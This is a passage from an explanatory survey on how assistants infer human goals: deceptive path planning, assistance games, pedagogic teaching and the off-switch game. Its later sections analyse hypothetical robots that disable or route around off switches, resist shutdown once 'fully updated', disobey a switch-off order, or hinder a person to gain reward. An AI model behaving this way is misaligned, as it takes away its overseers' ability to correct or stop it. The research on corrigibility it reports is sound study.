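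Suppose tea is worth 1 to someone, coffee 0.5 and juice 0, and they will accept an average of 0.6. The most random way to get that average is to have tea on 44% of mornings, coffee on 32% and juice on 24%. The observer can infer the person's preferences from these percentages. But the person could get the same average by having tea on 60% of mornings and juice on 40%. The observer would then conclude that the person liked coffee least, when it was their second choice.

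Chirra and colleagues' method works in a similar way. It creates a second reward function that rewards the agent for staying away from its best behaviour, and maximises this second reward while keeping the true reward above the minimum. In simulations, an observer that saw ten demonstrations from the merely random agent learned a reward function good enough for almost perfect performance. The misleading agent revealed much less about its true reward. In two grid worlds, the better version of the method cut the correlation between the true and inferred rewards to 0.03 and 0.05, even when the observer knew the agent's whole policy.

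The experiments also included two observers that expected to be misled. Each sorted the agent's behaviour into clusters and learned from only one, either a random cluster or the most common one. Both did worse than ordinary IRL, which treated all the behaviour as sincere. These methods were simple, though, and a better one might do more.

A person may also want to hide the limits on their resources. In Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry's *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the observer already knows what the agent is trying to achieve and wants to find its resource limit, much as a seller might vary its offers to discover a customer's budget. The observer reconstructs the limit with a consistency test from revealed preference theory. To prevent this, the agent slightly exceeds its limit, in ways chosen so that the true limit only just passes the test and looks like a poor explanation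 of its behaviour. In a simulated radar system, small breaches were enough to spoil the reconstruction, and hiding the limit more thoroughly required larger ones.

### Observers who expect deception

An observer that expects a bluff will interpret behaviour differently, and a person who knows this will change how they bluff, which the observer can anticipate in turn. Game theorists stop this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) finds an equilibrium for a game with two possible targets. Both sides know the map and the initial probability that each target is the real one, but only the attacker knows which one is. After each step, the defender commits one unit of protection to one target and can't move it later.

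For example, suppose a thief on the kitchen map wants either the tea or the coffee, and a guard adds one lock to one of the cupboards after every step. The prior probability that the thief wants the tea is 0.6. The guard's equilibrium strategy is to lock the tea whenever the thief gets closer to it than ever before, and otherwise to lock the coffee. A tea thief then faces 10 locks on any route, as many as if the guard had known the target from the start.

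A coffee thief can do better by walking straight ahead for six steps, which also brings them closer to the tea, and then turning right. The guard puts six locks on the tea and only four on the coffee. At equilibrium the tea thief walks straight ahead too, so the guard learns nothing from those six steps, and the probability of tea stays at 0.6 until the seventh step reveals the target.

On maps with obstacles there can be a middle phase in which some tea thieves leave the shared path early. With this prior, a third of them do. The tea thieves still on the path then make up 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of all thieves, the same share as the coffee thieves, so the guard's estimate is exactly 0.5. Once the path no longer leads closer to the tea, only coffee thieves remain on it.

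So an observer at equilibrium isn't fooled, in the sense that its probabilities are correct. When it assigns tea a probability of 0.5, half of the thieves on the path want tea. But it learns little until the thief would lose more than it gained by pretending. If the two routes separate at the door, deception is useless, and the thief goes directly to the target.

The next table compares how many times this guard and a second guard lock the right cupboard. The second guard assumes every thief takes an efficient route, and so always locks the cupboard that is more likely under the earlier formula.

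| Thief's target and route | Guard who assumes efficient routes | Guard at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Tea: two steps right, ahead, then left | 5 | 10 |
| Coffee: ahead, then right | 4 | 4 |
| Coffee: right, then ahead | 10 | 8 |

The feint in the first row fools the trusting guard but not the suspicious one. In the last row, however, the suspicious guard ends up with two fewer locks, even though the thief makes no attempt to hide. Rostobaya and colleagues also tested a map with obstacles, where the difference was small against an attacker playing the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium defender got 11.4 units on the real target and the trusting defender got 11. The game also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which is rarely true of a person and their own assistant.

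An observer can learn from repeated deception if it finds out afterwards whether its prediction was right. If someone always takes the same detour when they want tea, the observer can learn to associate that detour with tea. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 journeys across grids with five possible destinations. The observer was a neural network trained beforehand on honest paths. It saw roughly the first half of each journey, made a prediction, and then learned the true destination.

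The observer gradually learned to see through walkers that used a fixed style of deception. It also learned to see through walkers that changed their behaviour after each journey in response to its last prediction, because it had improved again by the time they adapted. A walker trained to anticipate how the observer would learn deceived it for much longer, but took slightly longer routes. Even so, when simulated pirates used the observer's predictions to chase the walkers, they caught every kind of walker more often as the observer gained experience. An assistant in a home may not improve like this, because if someone takes coffee to hide that they wanted tea, nobody tells the assistant afterwards.

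### What suspicion costs honest people

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues measured how readily people become suspicious. Thirty participants watched videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes delivering chemicals. They knew that some robots might have been tampered with and that certain combinations of chemicals could explode. They could press one button to report suspicious behaviour, then another to stop it or declare it safe.

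| Behaviour | Reported as suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.6 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 16.2 |
| Loitering near a dangerous goal | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| Keeping a safe and a dangerous goal equally likely | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 |
| Detours to random places on the way to a dangerous goal | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 |

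Deception did more to delay suspicion than to prevent it. Participants let the two kinds of walker that hid their goal get about three steps closer to danger before reporting them. Loitering kept people in doubt the longest. An average of eight actions passed between reporting it and deciding to stop it, compared with two to four for the other dangerous behaviours.

Participants also raised false alarms, as the first row shows. They reported nearly a quarter of the harmless behaviour and stopped about one case in eight, even though that behaviour was as direct as it could be. Four of the five kinds of video ended in danger, so participants had good reason to be wary. If only 10 robots in 1,000 were dangerous and people reacted at the same rates, they would report about 9 of the dangerous ones and 228 of the harmless ones, so 96% of the reports would be false alarms. People might be less wary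 if danger were that rare. But the study didn't include harmless robots that wandered, which would probably look more suspicious than harmless robots that moved directly.

An assistant that suspects its user can fail in a different way, because it may never become sure enough to act. With β = 2 and equal priors, a trusting assistant gives tea a probability of 0.88 after one reach for the kettle, and is almost certain after a few more. Now suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the person is hiding their taste by consistently aiming for the wrong machine. One reach then gives tea a probability of 0.80, and no number of reaches can raise it above 0.9, because a person hiding a preference for the other drink would reach for the kettle just as often. If the assistant waits until it is 95% sure before making tea, it will never make any, even for someone who honestly wants it.

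## Does it help that the human and the assistant are on the same side?

Most people want their assistant to get things right. Someone who wants tea and knows the assistant is watching has a reason to make that obvious, even if it takes an extra step. Most of the methods so far leave this reason out because they treat the person only as someone to observe. An assistance game treats the person and the assistant as a team with a single score.

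Fern, Natarajan and colleagues formulated an early version of the assistance problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), in which the assistant sees the person's actions but not their goal, and chooses its own actions to help. They treated the person as part of the environment, with behaviour that follows fixed probabilities. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly for what the assistant will learn from them.

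### The rules of the game

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of states, with one set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible values of θ, which describes what the person wants
- one reward function, R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ), whose value counts for both players
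- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

At the start, the person learns θ and the assistant doesn't. On every turn, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. They try to maximise the expected total of their discounted rewards. In the kitchen, θ could represent whether the person wants tea or coffee, and the reward R could be 1 when the right drink arrives, whoever makes it.

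These rules don't include teaching or asking, but both can raise the shared score. The person can raise it with a slow but clear action if that leads to better help later. The assistant can raise it by asking a question if the answer is likely to change what it does. The off-switch game applies similar reasoning to an assistant that a person may want to turn off. The person has no reason to deceive the assistant unless they share it with people who have other goals.

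Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, even though each player has to reason about the other. This decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and gives each of them a policy. It follows that the assistant can choose its actions using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering the history of the game.

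The reduced problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues prove that choosing the best help is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. The problem is much easier if the person can simply ignore unhelpful actions. For that case, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* shows that a simple short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knew the goal all along. The gap between the two, called regret, is at most the entropy of the prior over goals. Entropy measures uncertainty and grows slowly with the number of goals, from about 4.3 bits for 20 equally likely goals to about 10 bits for 1,000.

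### When the best demonstration is not the best action

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses to make two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

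Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. The robot assumes that people make whatever is worth most to them on their own turn. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and acts on the average, 0.25. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, because only a person with that θ would make that choice.

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
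|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each instead of two staples loses the person 0.02 on their own turn, but it shows the robot more clearly what they want, which gains them 4.1 on the robot's turn.

A robot that took this into account would no longer infer that θ is exactly 0.5 when the person makes one of each. Each policy is the best response to the other when the person makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × 51/92 = 51, the same as starting with one of each. About 11% of people fall in this range and gain 2.5 on average, or roughly 5%, while everyone else does the same as before.

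The gain is small here, but the example shows that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer the wrong goals even from a perfectly rational person's behaviour if it assumes the person isn't teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people steering a robot around a map with several good areas. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstration visited the other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, robots did better after the teaching demonstrations, even though they still interpreted them with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. They did best when they expected a moderate amount of error in the demonstrations, since perfect behaviour fits too many reward functions.

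### The assistant still has to assume how the person plays

The game gives the person a reason to teach, but the assistant still has to guess how they will do it. If the person makes one paperclip and one staple, that could mean θ is exactly 0.5 or only somewhere near the middle, depending on the kind of person. The best pair of policies is the best the two could do if they agreed on everything before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players in this way is infeasible when one is human.

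Common sense won't always settle which policies to use either. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) looks for an equilibrium in which the human acts to inform the robot and the robot interprets the actions with that in mind, but notes that there may be more than one such equilibrium. For example, someone might signal whether they want tea or coffee by putting out a blue cup or a white one. Blue for tea and white for coffee works, and so does the reverse. If the person uses one code and the assistant uses the other, the assistant gets every drink wrong, which is worse than if it had ignored the cups.

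The game also assumes the person knows θ, which isn't true of someone trying an unfamiliar menu. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who find out what they like by trying things. An assistant that took this learning into account helped all four kinds of imperfect learner in the test. Assistants that treated the choices as close to optimal could leave people worse off than having no help.

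### Literal and pedagogic people

If an assistant doesn't know whether someone is teaching, it has to decide which assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- A literal human simply pursues the goal.
- A literal robot assumes that the human is literal.
- A pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot the goal.
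- A pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot now gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, and a pedagogic robot gives 0. The robot can then take a short cut across the grass, worth 3 if the grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The literal robot expects the short cut to be worth 1/3 on average, so it takes it, and the pedagogic robot doesn't. Here is the average reward for each pair.

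| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in the same order in every game where both players get the same payoff, apart from ties. Write U(H, R) for the payoff, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof takes three lines:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human.
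2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The second line holds even if people teach imperfectly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

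This makes the literal robot safer in the worst case, but not always better on average. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot gains 0.5 when it is right about the person and loses 0.25 when it is wrong, so it is the better choice if more than a third of people teach.

### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved around small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. One group scored only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would get the learner's points as well. People in the second group tended to visit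 several safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops on safe tiles.

Each robot then guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also guessed slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, which contradicts the first line of the proof. This last difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest reading is that assuming people were teaching didn't help, even where it should have helped most.

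The proof is sound, so the real teachers can't have behaved like the teacher model. When Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated people who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot, as expected. The teacher model described only 70% of the real teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

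That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have done better. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more. Milli and Dragan also gave the robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted the teachers' moves far better, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate.

They use a small example to show how better prediction can lead to worse inference. In a kitchen version of it, an assistant has records of nine mornings. On the three tea mornings, the person went first to the teabags twice and the kettle once. On the six coffee mornings, they went first to the kettle twice and the coffee grinder four times. Model A has these proportions right. Model B has the tea proportions right but reverses the coffee ones, so it predicts that the person will go to the kettle first on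 two thirds of coffee mornings.

The records are four times as likely under model A as under model B. But when the person goes to the kettle, model A gives tea and coffee equal chances, while model B gives coffee a 2/3 chance. The person wanted coffee on two of the three mornings they went to the kettle, so model B infers the goal better.

Model B does better here because the assistant's prior is also wrong. The prior treats tea and coffee as equally likely, although the person had coffee twice as often, and model B's mistake happens to offset this. With the right prior, model A would give coffee 2/3 as well. The example therefore proves that the effect is possible, but it doesn't show what went wrong with the real teachers. Shah and colleagues' learned planner showed a similar gap between prediction and inference.

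### Games that one move can settle

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot on the grounds that it gives the person more control. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block, and the robot places the last.

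Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for shape A. If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that someone building A would always do this and someone building B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises only to 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds B. If the person places a block on top, the robot is certain that they want B. The person therefore gets B whatever they do. The same thing happens whenever the starting probability of A is below 1/3, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

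The person can resolve the ambiguity by taking the robot's reasoning into account. Someone who wants B can put their block in either place, but a block on top rules out A, so they should put it there. A block at the side must then mean that the person wants A. A robot that expects people to reason like this builds whichever shape they want, whatever its prior. Signalling this way takes no extra work, because B needs a block in both places anyway.

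Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if every goal has its own signals like this and sending them loses no reward. They prove that in such games one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies for the whole game, because the human's first move reveals the goal. The calculation is fast, taking time proportional to the product of the number of goals, the number of human actions and the number of assistant actions.

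The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who thinks about how a slightly error-prone literal robot would respond, and who acts on even a tiny advantage. Real people are less exact. With the robot's β set to 1 and a prior of 0.2 for A, a block at the side raises the probability of A to 0.71 if the person's β is 5. If the person's β is 2, the probability rises to only 0.42, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

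The code can also make things worse for a person who doesn't know it. At the same prior, a literal robot always builds B and is wrong 20% of the time. The pedagogic robot is never wrong with a person who follows the code perfectly. But a literal person who wants B puts the first block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds A, so it is wrong 40% of the time with literal people. These results match the order of Milli and Dragan's ranking. The extra control goes to people who know how the robot will interpret their actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation and didn't test the robot with people.

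### A building assistant with 10^400 possible goals

Another option is to use recordings to learn how people behave around an assistant. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in the computer game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

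They first built a model of the human from recordings of people, and kept it fixed while they trained the assistant. This makes the game similar again to the version by Fern and colleagues, where the person is part of the environment. The model can show teaching behaviour only if the people in the recordings taught.

Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were trained to build as well as possible, and one of them was roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated the recordings. The last three combined imitation with planning, so their moves were directed at the goal but weighted towards those a person might make. The table shows four of the eight models, and a lower prediction error is better.

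| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. Those trained with imitation and planning did best, although pure imitation predicted people's moves slightly better.

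An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and usually lost a point by placing the wrong block. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

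Their method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to search possible futures before it moves. Working with a simulated person based on pure imitation, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant. It also cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

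The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The first learned to predict the builder's next move, as an autocomplete program does. The second began with the same training, then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. Working with a simulated person who combined imitation and planning, these two built 2% and 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. But the second assistant had few recordings of human help to learn from, and the researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings.

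Sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and then they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

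This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work with real people and a very large number of goals. But the participants had the plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and the assistant had trained on houses from the same collection. Every goal was also an arrangement of blocks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that such solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle conversation or goals expressed in ordinary language.

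### What a pair can learn together

None of these methods guarantees that a person and an assistant who start without a shared code will find a good one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method that has such a guarantee and needs only a practical amount of computation. The pair plays many short rounds. In each round, the person learns a new goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

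The benchmark for the pair's total reward is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. With the proposed algorithms, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's average. The shortfall from that 63% level shrinks slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person convey a new policy to the assistant through a series of actions.

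No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The difficulty comes from having fewer signals than goals. Suppose someone has two gestures and 50 possible moods, and the assistant can cook 30 dishes, each of which suits some of the moods. The pair has to choose two dishes that between them suit as many moods as possible. With more gestures and dishes, this becomes the maximum coverage problem, where guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result is intractable. Action-separable games avoid the difficulty because every goal has its own signal. The limit applies only to the hardest games, so a pair may do much better in an ordinary one.

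The assistant in these algorithms doesn't need a model of the person's behaviour. For each action the person might take, it tracks how much reward its own responses have produced and adjusts them accordingly. It can do this because it sees the reward after every round, which an assistant watching someone make breakfast normally doesn't. The demanding assumptions are about the person, who has to follow a prescribed algorithm. Before each action, they must use the full record of their past wishes to work out good policies for themselves and the assistant, then follow their own.

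The guarantee also requires that the person's wishes don't depend on what happens in the game. They can change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the wishes can react to what the two players have done, no learning method can provide such a guarantee. With three possible wishes and two signals, in some games any pair of learners loses an average of at least one sixth of the maximum reward per round, however long they play. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants next.

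## What should an assistant do when it cannot be sure of the goal?

Even when an assistant shares a person's goal, it often has to act before it knows what that goal is. It can tell the person its plan and let them veto it, ask them a question, or look for a way to help that is useful whatever the goal turns out to be.

Suppose an assistant tidying the kitchen finds an old tea tin. From what it has seen, it gives a probability of 0.6 that the person would like the tin gone and 0.4 that it is a keepsake. Throwing it out is worth 10 to the person in the first case and −10 in the second, and leaving it alone is worth 0. On average, throwing it out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so an assistant that has to decide alone will throw it out.

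### Letting the person say no

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a very small assistance game. A robot can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

A person who always judges correctly will let the assistant throw out the tin only if they don't want it, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and does better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

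Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on what they want. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1. A robot that is certain of its goal also gains nothing from waiting. If the person might press the switch by mistake, the robot has a reason to disable it, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, a robot can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off.

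People do make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not they want the tin, waiting is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the assistant would be wrong to throw the tin out. If the person errs 10% of the time, for example, waiting is worth 5. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the assistant should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

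Sometimes the person is the worse judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also work out a version in which the action's value could be any number. The robot's belief about it is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The gain from waiting is then:

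gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × Pr(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to approve the action as its value rises. With lightning it is zero, which leaves only the loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

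Under the formula, a robot made as unsure as possible would always defer, but it couldn't tell good actions from bad ones, so it would have nothing useful to propose. In simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

An assistant uses its own beliefs to decide whether to defer, so a wrong model of the person's behaviour distorts that decision too. Suppose it has misread a habit and puts the probability that the person wants the tin gone at 0.95, when the evidence supports only 0.6. It calculates an expected value of 9 for throwing the tin out and 8.5 for consulting the person, who errs 10% of the time, so it throws the tin out. At a probability of 0.6, the expected values are 2 and 5, so it should have consulted the person.

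The kettle habit has a more extreme effect. After twenty mornings, the assistant put the odds at about 80 trillion to one in favour of the coffee drinker wanting tea. If it offers tea and treats each refusal as evidence as strong as a reach, the person would have to refuse 16 times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot an order in every round. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and then does whatever it estimates is best, which may not be what the person asked for. If its models are right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It should obey every order only if the person never errs. Otherwise it obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

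Misjudging how error-prone the person is, a quantity represented by β, affects some robots but not others. One type infers the preferences that make the person's orders most likely, without using a prior. Its choices are the same whatever value of β it assumes, because β only rescales the preferences it infers. It also follows the first order it receives if at least some preferences it can represent would make that order the best one. A Bayesian robot does better when all its assumptions are right, but it has neither safeguard, because β affects how much weight it gives to orders compared with its prior.

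Leaving out something the person cares about is more dangerous. Suppose an assistant can bring a small, medium or large cup, and assumes that only size matters and that bigger is either always better or always worse. The person asks for the medium cup because its handle is comfortable. Under the assistant's assumption, the medium cup can't be the best choice, so the assistant treats the request as a mistake and brings a different cup.

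In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the best possible performance. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features rather than too few.

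The robot can also test whether it has the right features. It obeys all of its first ten orders, and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one if that order had been the first it received. A robot with the right features almost always would. If the robot often disagrees with the orders, it is probably missing some features, and it keeps obeying. This check helped the robots with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse in the long run.

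The test can't catch every error, though, as Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Suppose an assistant can't tell decaffeinated coffee from ordinary coffee. The person orders decaf every evening, and the assistant records each order as "coffee". It predicts these orders perfectly, so it passes the test and starts serving ordinary coffee.

Carey's main example is a programming mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, and calculates 54 where it should get −50. This robot rates the risky action as good whatever the person's preferences are, so it takes that action whatever they say. In 5% of cases the person loses 50, which lowers their average by 2.5. They can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so they lose on average whatever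 they do.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carey tries several ways of making the robot corrigible.

| Off switch | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The robot chooses whether to obey it | Below 0 |
| The robot has to obey it | 0.9 |
| The robot has to obey it, but can find a way round it | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |

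The first switch fails because the faulty robot, though still unsure what the person wants, considers no possibility that gives it a reason to stop. The last switch fails because working robots also shut down to collect the reward. A subtler scheme gives the robot exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on. This works if bypassing the switch would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but fails if it would slightly increase it.

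The off-switch theorem holds, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct, and an off switch is needed mainly when they are wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, which is hard to achieve, as the last two rows of the table show.

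### What happens when there is nothing left to learn?

An assistant that is unsure of a person's goal defers because the person knows something it doesn't. But it might learn the same thing by watching the person, and then it would have no further reason to defer. This objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.

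In the tea tin example, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. An assistant could get close to 6 by disabling its off switch, watching until it was sure, and then deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the off switch being the robot's only source of information. An assistant that expects to learn more later may therefore resist being switched off now.

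That might not matter if the assistant ended up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks their favourite colour, is told "red" and makes red paperclips. It is uncertain only about the colour, so once it learns that, it has no reason to let anyone switch it off.

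Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell, whose research centre developed assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Even if they had ruled out the true goal, he argued, people would probably still do far better with the AI than without it, as long as they had left in a goal that was only 0.1% different. He also said that continuing to watch people is an action, so the AI has a reason to ask permission if watching might do harm. He sees no problem with watching that is certain to be harmless.

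Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which may be well before it is certain. He expects that an AI following any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up with goals far from what they value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't make an AI accept correction, although that AI wouldn't need any.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement comes down to whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectable, wrong model of what people want. The kettle habit suggests it could, because the mistake there was in the behaviour model, which a prior that includes the true goal doesn't fix. Russell's figure of 0.1% also measures how much value people would lose, and Skalse and Abate show that a small error in the model doesn't guarantee a small loss. Neither point shows that a learned goal would usually be as bad as Yudkowsky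 expects.

Deference can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. In the first round, the robot proposes an action and the person tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that the action was bad, but it might still find a good one in the remaining 99 rounds. So instead of switching off, it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes a different action in the next.

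This disobedience is not disastrous, because the robot never takes the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave fix the problem by giving the person a third option, "wait", for when they dislike a proposal but want the robot to stay on, so someone who tells it to switch off must mean it. Freedman and Gleave also suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since most of the robots that failed their test paused or became more cautious.

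### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

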